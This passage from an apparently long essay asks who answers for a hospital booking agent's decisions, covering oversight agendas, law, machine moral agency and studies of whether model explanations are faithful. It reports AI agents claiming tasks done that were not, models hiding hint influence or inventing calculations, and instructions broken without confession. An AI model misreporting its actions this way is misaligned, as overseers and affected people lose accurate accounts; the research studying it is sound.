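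Baum and colleagues require an agenda to be articulable, meaning that its form must preserve the structure of reasons. One reason can outweigh another, and a fact that normally settles a matter may not do so in an unusual case. A closed list of rules loses this structure, and so does a single score for the agent to maximise. If the hospital tells its program only to minimise empty slots, nobody there will later be able to say how the program was supposed to treat a patient who missed her reminder because she was ill, since nobody had considered such a case.

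The agenda also helps with harms that no single action reveals. Baum and colleagues imagine that their secretary agent, which works for the head of a research group, turns down meetings over the course of a week. It has a good reason each time, but the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head would never have approved this pattern. If a student complains, she can't sensibly defend each refusal, since she didn't make any of them, but she can answer for the agenda. She might justify it by arguing that the other commitments were more urgent, or concede that it should have treated supervision differently and offer the excuse that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen this. The student is entitled to this answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed when it turned down a particular meeting.

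The company that supplied the agent has to answer if the head of the group wrote a reasonable agenda and checked the results conscientiously, but the software didn't follow the agenda. She and the company may then both be fully answerable for the same harm.

This is the most practical version of the view, because people who follow it know what to do before anyone is hurt and can explain themselves afterwards. It is also demanding. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an appearance of control without changing anything. They also cite live tests in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't, so an overseer who relies only on the agent's own reports may be checking false information. They think people should put off using a system that can't meet their requirements.

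Their account also covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents. They leave institutions for later work, but the booking agent belongs to a hospital. Its agenda would have to combine the views of doctors, schedulers and finance staff, some of whom will have left by the time a patient complains. Someone would need the job of defending the whole agenda, including the parts she had argued against.

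### A machine that carries the answer

A hospital's medical director can't reply to every text message, even if the hospital has an excellent agenda. In a project called "Making Systems Answer", researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked for a way to make human answers available on a larger scale. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos brought together colleagues from law, philosophy and informatics for the project, which was due to run for 30 months from January 2022.

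The project treats answerability as a dialogue. In Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues' *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, a poster from the project, answers include apologies, promises, reforms and restitution as well as explanations. The poster compares organisations to people, who often don't understand or control the causes of their own behaviour but still answer to one another. Moral dialogue helps them do so even when nobody has a good explanation. The researchers hope that organisations can similarly become more responsible for their systems by having to answer for them, even where it is uncertain who was responsible at first.

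This gives the patient a reason to ask beyond finding out what happened on Tuesday. A hospital that has to respond to her may discover the rule about unconfirmed scans and change it. The danger is that it will learn to write better letters instead. The outcome depends largely on whether the people who answer can also change the system. In 2025, the team turned its work into a handbook, *Making Systems Answer: A Practitioner's Handbook for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, to get industry and government to adopt more responsible practices.

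Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) also built a prototype chatbot, which they call a mediator agent. In *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, they illustrate the need for it with the real case of Kathryn, a hospital patient with endometriosis. A member of staff told her, without explanation, that she would get no more opioids. An automated system had given her a high score for risk of addiction. She later discovered that it had counted medication for her pets, which was listed under her name. The hospital had bought the system from another company, and the data came from pharmacies, other healthcare providers and the state, so it was hard to say who should answer her.

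The mediator would take Kathryn through up to three stages:

- **Explanation.** The mediator gives her the reasons it has on file, and she can challenge them. If it has no reason on file, it asks the organisation, which has given it a list of roles and the people who fill them.
- **Action update.** If she says that the decision rested on false information, the organisation can check this and change the decision.
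- **Remedy.** She can ask for compensation, for example, or for a promise to change the algorithm so that it doesn't harm other people in the same way.

In the worked example, Kathryn tells the chatbot that the information about her prescriptions is wrong, and it connects her to a human representative. She could have asked for one at any point. The hospital confirms the error, resumes her treatment, and offers her a remedy, which she accepts.

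This is a demonstration with a cooperative hospital, not a trial. It also begins after somebody has established that an automated system made the decision, which may be the hardest thing for a patient to find out. The organisation keeps most of the power, because it can refuse to change a decision if the change would cost too much, and the mediator then moves on to the remedy. A patient who disputes the cost would need someone outside the hospital to appeal to.

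The prototype does show how a machine that passes on an organisation's answers differs from one that answers for itself. The mediator meets Tigard's definition of technological answerability, since it recognises a demand for an answer and responds accordingly. But it gives reasons that the organisation put on file, and the remedy it offers is the organisation's to give. If it promises Kathryn that her pets' prescriptions will never count against her again, the hospital has made that promise, and the hospital breaks it if they do. A machine that answered for itself would have to make the promise itself, and Kathryn would have to be able to hold the machine to it.

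A text from the booking agent that begins "The hospital is sorry" is therefore more honest than one that begins "I'm sorry", if someone at the hospital has authorised the apology. Tigard objects that the patient loses the direct exchange when a proxy answers for the machine, but this arrangement keeps most of what made that exchange useful. She still gets a reply in seconds from the program that cancelled the scan, and she also knows that the hospital answers for it.

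### Whom the law asks

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and found the suggestion remarkable. It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay Moffatt several hundred dollars.

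The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the view that the answers a company's machine gives are the company's own. The case also shows that a tribunal can hold a company liable without learning why its machine went wrong. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt got the money without ever learning why the chatbot had been wrong.

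European law goes further towards requiring an explanation. As Keküllüoğlu and colleagues describe it, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 lets people contest such decisions in certain circumstances and ask for a human to intervene. Coeckelbergh wrote in 2019 that the regulation provided a right to information but not yet a right to an explanation.

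In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that difference in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

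That is close to what the patient needs. She can learn from "If you had confirmed by Monday evening, you would have kept your appointment" what made the difference and what to do next time. It is less clear that the GDPR entitles her to such an explanation, because Article 22 covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing an urgent cancer scan would probably qualify, but moving a routine scan by a day might not.

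Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision that affects them relies on certain high-risk AI systems. The deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system, must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not obviously include ordinary appointment scheduling, so this right may not help the patient either.

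Each of these laws places the duty on a person or an organisation, never on the machine. None requires anyone to acknowledge that the patient deserved better. A hospital could comply fully by sending her an accurate paragraph that nobody there had given much thought.

### Who should answer the patient

The patient should get her answer from the hospital, and the hospital should decide who will give it before she asks. The manager in charge of bookings is probably the best person to give it, if she can change what the program does. She can explain why the hospital allowed a program to cancel scans without asking, and admit that nobody had noticed the rule it had learned. The manager owes the patient this even if she took every reasonable precaution. The company that sold the program owes the patient an answer too, but the patient shouldn't have to track down its engineers.

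The booking agent can still send the message. It can tell the patient which consideration was decisive, book her a new slot and pass her complaint to the manager. None of this requires it to be a moral agent, because the hospital is answering through it.

However, the manager can speak with authority only about her own decisions. To explain why the booking agent chose this scan over the one at ten o'clock, she has to rely on the program's records or its reports about itself. If those are wrong, she will sincerely tell the patient something false.

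## The view that machines could become moral agents

The manager answers for the booking agent because the agent can't answer for itself. Some philosophers think this could change. They argue either that a machine could one day meet the usual conditions of moral agency, or that those conditions are too strict.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the second line in an early defence of "mind-less morality", published in 2004. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler says such views deny that mental states play a role in moral agency. Since 2004, a growing number of writers have separated the question of whether something is a moral agent from the question of whether it is morally responsible. This makes it easier for a machine to qualify as a moral agent. But if moral agents needn't be responsible for what they do, knowing that the booking agent is one doesn't tell the patient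 whether it owes her an answer. Semler considers such accounts highly revisionary, and tries to show that a machine could meet a more demanding standard.

### Four capacities without feeling

Semler imagines helping a team of computer scientists who can give a robot any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of an experience such as pain. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which only means that information is available to it for reasoning and memory. On her account, moral agency requires four capacities, none of which depends on feeling.

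A moral agent must be able to act intentionally. On the standard theory, this means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. Beliefs don't need a feel. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder for Semler, because wanting something often does have a feel. But a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without craving it, and Semler thinks the same is true of the teacher's further desire to share what she knows. Intentions are largely plans, which don't need a feel either.

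A moral agent must also have moral concepts, such as wrongness and equality. Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they lack these concepts. Semler takes having a concept to mean being able to use it accurately and flexibly. A robot that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions, just as a blind person with a colour detector can't fully grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even why. Semler adds that it would be odd to say she had no concept of blue.

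An agent is responsive to moral reasons if it notices morally relevant facts, treats them as counting for or against an action, and changes its decisions accordingly. A booking agent with this capacity would notice that a patient had mentioned chest pain, count that against cancelling her scan, and not cancel it. It would also have decided differently if the facts had been different. People often feel moved by such reasons, but Semler points out that they also make moral decisions without any such feeling, and that feelings can mislead them.

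Finally, a moral agent must understand why things are right or wrong. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's test of this, which is a test of reasoning abilities. Someone who understands why it is wrong to cancel an appointment without notice can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as moving the appointment to a distant hospital. One objection is that understanding also takes empathy, because psychopaths can often tell what others feel without sharing the feeling, and they behave badly. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who are bad, or that other failings may disqualify them, since many also have trouble governing themselves rationally.

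### Whether understanding needs some feeling

Véliz's argument that only a being that feels can understand harm directly challenges Semler's claim about understanding. Semler doubts that people come to understand each other's suffering by extending their own experience. A woman who has been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for doing so. People also know it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine what its pain is like.

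These examples don't settle whether moral understanding requires feeling. Having been sad may be necessary for understanding depression even if it isn't enough. Someone who can't imagine an octopus's pain has still learned from her own case what sort of thing pain is. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that nobody has yet met a being with moral understanding but no consciousness. She claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think feeling is required. In her view, they must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a little experience of pain would supply what is missing.

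Hills's test suggests an explanation. A robot could say that a cancellation was wrong because it left the patient in pain for another week. If someone asked why that mattered, the robot could add that pain is bad for people, but it would have to take this on trust. Semler could reply that most people can't say much more about why pain is bad, which is true, but they don't have to take anyone's word for it. The robot's grasp of this premise is weaker, even if it draws all the same conclusions from it. This matters less for the booking agent's duties, which are mostly about treating patients fairly, keeping promises and giving notice. It is easier to believe that something without feelings could understand a broken promise than that it could understand pain.

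Semler admits that her argument won't convince people who base responsibility on emotions, as Strawson and Shoemaker do. This is a large exception, because much of the debate about answerability starts from their work. The machine she describes fits better with Smith's account, which bases responsibility on a person's judgments about reasons.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, asks much less of a machine. Gogoshin starts from how people actually hold each other responsible, and argues roughly as follows:

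1. To be a morally responsible agent is to meet the standards at work in our practices of praise and blame.
2. People can't observe each other's motives, so these practices mostly respond to behaviour.
3. They also mostly shape behaviour, because the sting of blame and the pleasure of approval give people non-moral reasons to conform.
4. The standard at work is therefore the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require.
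5. Some robots could have this capacity.
6. Therefore, some robots could be morally responsible agents.

In support of the second premise, Gogoshin notes that people rarely ask someone why she did the right thing, and often praise a man for helping when he only wanted to impress onlookers. To illustrate the third, Gogoshin imagines a man who promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to turn up next time. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if nobody had resented it, so he may have learned only to avoid resentment. People need this sensitivity to approval and disapproval to learn to conform. Robots don't need it if engineers can build them to conform, and Gogoshin leaves it to others to determine whether engineers can.

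Gogoshin uses "moral autonomy" to mean the ability to act for moral reasons, and doesn't expect robots to have it. Many adults may not have much of it either, so a community that required it of its members would have to exclude them.

An agent can conform to a norm without being able to answer for what it does. Suppose two receptionists never cancel an appointment without calling first, one because she believes patients are entitled to notice and the other because she is afraid of her supervisor. Their records are identical, and usually nobody needs to know which is which. If a patient asks why they called, the first can say that patients deserve notice. The second can truthfully say only that she would otherwise be in trouble, which is a poor reason but still her own. A robot that conforms without acting on any reason has no reason of its own to give, even if it complies with a norm that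 requires it to produce explanations on request.

The second premise also fits poorly with answerability. The patient asks for an explanation because something has gone wrong, and Gogoshin grants that people look harder at motives in such cases. They may often misjudge them, but they still care whether a slight was accidental or contemptuous.

Gogoshin concedes that robots couldn't do everything we want from people we blame. A robot might apologise and make amends, but it would feel no guilt, and the person it had wronged might not be satisfied. Gogoshin points out that we already face this problem with some people, including some who struggle with addiction or mental disorder, and proposes "alternative accountability structures", social institutions that take responsibility for those who can't. The institution behind the booking agent is the hospital, so the patient would again have to turn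 to the manager.

### A functional kind of guilt

Nicholas Sars (2022) considers whether future systems might have functional equivalents of the attitudes people bring to these exchanges. The Gradient's essay on punishing military robots describes one, which it calls "machine guilt". This is an internal state that represents an action as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and leads the robot to evaluate such actions differently in future. People's criticism would trigger it. It needn't be unpleasant, and it might cover only one kind of work, just as an expert Go program can't play chess.

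A booking agent with machine guilt could learn from one patient's complaint to stop cancelling anyone's unconfirmed scans, while the present one would need retraining. But suppose a man complains furiously because the program gave his slot to an emergency. If it then gives emergencies lower priority, it is reacting to his anger. A conscientious receptionist might feel bad after the same call without concluding that she had done wrong. A real equivalent of guilt would have to include the ability to reject an unfair reproach, which requires the program to weigh the complaint against its reasons for the decision. Machine guilt therefore depends on responsiveness to moral reasons and can't replace it.

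### Companies as a comparison

People already ask for reasons from things that don't have minds like ours. A hospital, as an organisation, can explain its policies and admit that one was a mistake. The philosopher Christian List argued in 2021 that some AI systems could be responsible in much the way that some companies are. As Gogoshin summarises the argument, a responsible entity must be able to make normative judgments about its choices, respond correctly to those judgments, and get the information it needs to make them. It must also have enough control to choose between its options. A company can make normative judgments through a compliance department or an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't make them too, though he thinks whether any does is an empirical question.

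A committee can have a stated reason for a policy even if its members voted for it with different motives, so an answer needn't report what went on in a single mind. Similarly, a program might have a reason that belongs to its whole decision procedure rather than to any one part.

However, the hospital relies on people to answer for what it does. The members of its ethics committee know what it is like to wait for a scan, and a manager who reads the patient's letter can see that a policy is unfair and argue against it. Semler makes the related point that companies aren't conscious but have conscious members. An AI system could have a component that checks each cancellation against a set of norms and blocks some of them. This component resembles a compliance department, but no one inside it understands the norms, so it is an open question whether it makes normative judgments or only filters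 outputs. Companies are good evidence that an agent can be responsible without having a single mind, but not that it can be responsible without any minds at all.

### How language models handle moral reasons

Semler doesn't think any existing system is a moral agent. One reason she gives in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), is how developers train chatbots. People rank possible replies, and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they rank highly. She compares the chatbot to a man who holds back a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet isn't a moral one. If the people doing the ranking had preferred sexist replies, the chatbot would have learned to produce those instead.

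A chatbot's good conduct therefore depends on its teachers, as a child's does. Semler thinks children differ in that they learn to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts that this kind of training can give a chatbot the same ability. Much of her evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models, which did badly on multi-step problems. It is worth testing directly whether newer models respond to moral reasons, however they were trained.

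Language models seem able to identify the moral reasons that bear on a case. MoReBench pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis should cover. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write the checklists themselves. In a sample of 100 cases, three leading models captured 84–89% of the content of the philosophers' lists, whereas their free-form analyses of the dilemmas had scored 68–72%. Another language model did the scoring.

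Four much smaller models captured 81–86% on the checklist task, although their free-form answers scored only 54–58%. If small models do nearly as well as leading ones, the task probably measures little more than knowledge of which considerations people tend to raise. Zhu and Lazar treat organising these considerations into a reasonable answer as a separate ability.

Many tests also make the task easier by pointing out the morally relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) introduces scenarios that mix these facts with irrelevant details. This is closer to what the booking agent faces, for example when a patient mentions a new symptom halfway through a message about parking. According to Zhu and Lazar, models reasoned at a human level or better under favourable conditions, but irrelevant factors could shift their judgments.

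An agent that responds to reasons should change its decision when relevant facts change, and not otherwise. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, whereas closeness to the victims had the largest effect in a survey of 132 people.

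The models clearly took account of the details of the dilemmas, but it is less clear that they changed their answers for good reasons. A family tie is a new fact that many people consider relevant. The other two changes mainly made existing facts more prominent, because Sauter and Schirmer aimed to keep the core outcomes the same. An agent that had given the hostages' lives their proper weight the first time might have no reason to change its answer.

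In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, irrelevant story before each moral dilemma, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to follow the moral rule. For one small model, the average drop was over 30% even when the right answer was clear, as in a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. That model also did worse after pleasant and neutral stories, so any extra text may lower its performance. The stories had little effect on how GPT-4.1, a larger model, judged other people's conduct. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Such lapses therefore can't rule out moral agency by themselves, although a hospital using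 these models would want them to be rare.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more sceptical. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had a language model sort more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people, and the stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" because the models seem to have picked up the language of mature moral thought without the development behind it.

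The high and uniform scores are weak evidence of this. A model that learned from adults' writing need not pass through the stages of childhood, and two answers can belong to the same stage while citing different considerations. It is more worrying that some models gave reasons that fitted a higher stage than the actions they chose, though for most models the two broadly agreed.

Someone who answers for an act also has to stand by her reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a concern from Haas and colleagues that models can respond from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than one stable standpoint. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model's outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons", because learned probabilities fully describe how the model works. That argument could also rule out the receptionist,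 since a full description of her neurons might not mention her reasons either. The point about commitment is harder to dismiss. If the booking agent defends a cancellation to one patient and condemns an identical one to the next, it hasn't taken a position on either. Semler cites a 2023 experiment in which models often abandoned correct answers when users pushed back, even with bad arguments.

### The booking agent and its successor

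The booking agent that cancels unconfirmed scans two days ahead is not a moral agent on Semler's account. It also fails Gogoshin's easier test, because its rule is meant to prevent empty slots and doesn't account for what patients are owed. A version built on a current language model could recognise many of the considerations against a cancellation, and would often respond to them. But the models in these studies only wrote about cases or picked options, so the results don't show that a model would notice such considerations unprompted during routine work, or keep to its reasons over thousands of conversations.

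A more capable successor might do both. Suppose it spots the symptom in the message about parking and keeps the scan for that reason. It changes its decision when a patient points out something it overlooked, but not when she merely gets angry. It treats similar patients alike for months and handles new kinds of cases sensibly. If tests also showed that the considerations it cited drove its decisions, there would be little reason to deny that it acted on them. When it cancelled a scan and wrote "An urgent case needed it", it would be giving its own justification, and the patient would be right to put her question to it.

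The successor still might not be a fit target for blame. Semler's thesis distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for them, and the successor might become only the first kind. It could then wrong the patient without being blameworthy, and its "I'm sorry" could acknowledge that wrong even if it felt no regret. Semler also argues that a lack of consciousness would make even a moral agent unsuitable for some roles in the moral community. The hospital would still have to answer for putting the program in charge of bookings, just as it has to answer for whom it hires as a receptionist.

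## Whether a machine's answer says why it acted

If the urgent case had nothing to do with the cancellation, the message "An urgent case needed it" misleads the patient, regardless of who we think is answering her. It lacks what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which a system's account of its behaviour matches what produced the behaviour. An unfaithful account can still be plausible, and nobody reading this message would think to doubt it, because an urgent case would be a good reason to cancel a scan.

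### How a program comes to explain itself

The booking agent may be two programs, one that scores appointments and cancels the lowest-scoring ones, and a language model that writes to patients. In that case the language model had no part in the cancellation, and its explanation is no more first-hand than the manager's. The explanation can draw on the log if the hospital gives the model access, but otherwise it is only a guess.

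Alternatively, a single language model might do both jobs. It produces text in small pieces, each about a word long. For each piece, it runs the whole conversation so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The model cancels the scan by writing an instruction to the calendar in this way. When the patient texts "Why did you do that?", her question joins the text, and the model writes a reply by the same procedure. It doesn't have to look up what caused the cancellation. The model can use intermediate results from the earlier arithmetic, called activations, later in the same conversation, but nothing guarantees that its reply uses the relevant ones.

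Training mostly determines how a model explains a cancelled appointment. The model learns from a large amount of human writing, which includes many such explanations, and then from people's ratings of its replies. Both teach it to write what a sensible receptionist might say. Raters usually can't see the computation behind the model's action, so they can't reward a reply for matching it.

For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the activations inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One path through the model estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model wrote 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and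 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

The school method works, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them. A booking agent could similarly learn one way of choosing which scans to cancel and another way of talking about cancellations, without anyone intending to deceive the patient.

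Other false accounts are more troubling. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. But their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside a model, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the two paths.

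### Planting a cue

Tracing takes hours of human effort even for a short prompt, so most tests of faithfulness work from the outside:

1. A researcher asks a model a question and records its answer.
2. She asks again, with a cue added that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, she infers that the cue made the difference.
4. She reads the model's explanation to see whether it acknowledges the cue.

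The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose explanations acknowledge the cue. To test the booking agent, the hospital could replay Tuesday morning twice, the second time with a note in the patient's file that she once complained. If the agent cancels her scan only when the note is there, but tells her the reason was an urgent case, its answer is unfaithful.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023, they gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but the pattern never appeared in the reasoning they wrote.

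Newer "reasoning models" write a long draft, or chain of thought, before they answer, but this draft can still leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drafts acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Drafts that left out the hint's influence tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of candour. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their drafts mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

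Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions with and without hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or that somebody had broken into the answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the drafts acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's size barely predicted it. The drafts acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

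These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria for an acknowledgment were broader. Scoring Young's data by a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So none of these figures can be taken as the chance that a machine's explanation is true. They do show that a cue can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and that this happens often.

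The patient wouldn't normally see the booking agent's draft, only its message. Young searched for words that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hints in 93% of its drafts and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it, which may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. Leaving something out of a short answer is less serious than leaving it out of a reply to someone who asks why. Still, a hospital that keeps the drafts may have a better account of a cancellation than the one it sent the patient.

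Planted cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem without them. It looks for contradictions in a model's answers to ordinary questions. Suppose someone asks the booking agent whether Ann has waited longer than Beth, and separately whether Beth has waited longer than Ann. If it says yes both times and gives a different argument each time, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Models that write drafts did better on such tests but weren't entirely faithful either.

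### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation that leaves something out can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps someone else predict its behaviour. In one example, a model judges whether a person has heart disease from his medical details and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a slightly different person. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study. They also seemed to contain information about the model that an outside observer couldn't have supplied.

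This is compatible with the results from planted cues. A model may usually base its answers on blood pressure and cite it in its explanations, which makes them good guides to most of its answers. But a professor's opinion may change its answer in one case without appearing in the explanation. The patient is asking about one case, so she can learn from a generally reliable explanation how the booking agent tends to treat people like her and still be wrong about what happened on Tuesday.

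*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, discusses an experiment that comes closer to her question. Researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly set weights for the options' attributes. The models learned these weights well. The weights that best explained their choices correlated with the set weights at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at .54 and .50. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights, so the trained ones weren't relying on common sense.

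Correlations of this size leave plenty of room for error, and the researchers acknowledge two possible explanations for them. The models may have monitored how they were choosing, or the training may have stored a fact about their preferences that they later recalled. An accurate recalled fact could be nearly as good for the patient. If the booking agent reported that it gives waiting time twice the weight of travelling distance, she wouldn't much care where the report came from. But a stored fact describes a general habit, and it might not reveal that something unusual had influenced this cancellation.

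Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds: they can know what they are thinking in a way that nobody else can. Researchers still dispute whether language models have anything similar. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it outperformed a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences, and found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained what had looked like an advantage in self-knowledge.

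Another apparent success, in which models sometimes report their temperature (the setting that controls how randomly they pick words), turned out to rest on text that anyone can read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request tends to report a high temperature whatever the real setting is, and that another model can guess the temperature just as well from the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

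### Noticing a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's models by changing their activations directly. He recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced in a model, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The word appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't have read the answer there.

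Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own reply. The standard versions of the models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so 20% is far better than guessing. Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, the most capable models in the study, did best overall, so later models may well do better.

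In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model gave something like an excuse, replying that the word was an accident. But when he had planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks some internal record of what it was about to say before it calls an answer an accident. Tampering with that record can make the model accept a word it would otherwise have disowned.

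Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, it depends on the state it describes, and the model learns of that state internally instead of from its own output. He also requires the model to have registered the state before putting it into words, though he found only indirect evidence of this. The patient needs only a report that is accurate and depends on the state it describes. If the program can accurately report why it cancelled her scan by reading a good record of its decision, she has what she asked for. Introspection matters mainly when there is no such record. Even then, a correct report may contain invented details. When a model said that an injected thought felt "overly intense", Lindsey could confirm the thought but not the feeling.

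### Training a model to confess

Better training might make a model's reports more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt at this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers a request as usual. It is then told to write a confession, in which it lists what the request required, says whether its answer complied, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

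In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence but got the actual lengths wrong. It then wrote in its confession that the numbers were wrong.

Across tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the average chance that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI calculates this figure over all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher unless every answer broke an instruction. If half did, for instance, the model would have failed to confess nearly 9% of those violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. It describes the work as a small proof of concept.

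This is a promising way for a hospital to find out that its booking agent had ignored a rule. It wouldn't necessarily reveal why, because a confession is about whether the model complied. The OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model turns itself in, collects a reward and keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving. A receptionist who admits her mistake risks the patient's anger and perhaps her job, and the patient may respect her for it. The model loses nothing by confessing, so its confession has to earn trust by being accurate.

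### Reasons that change with the instructions

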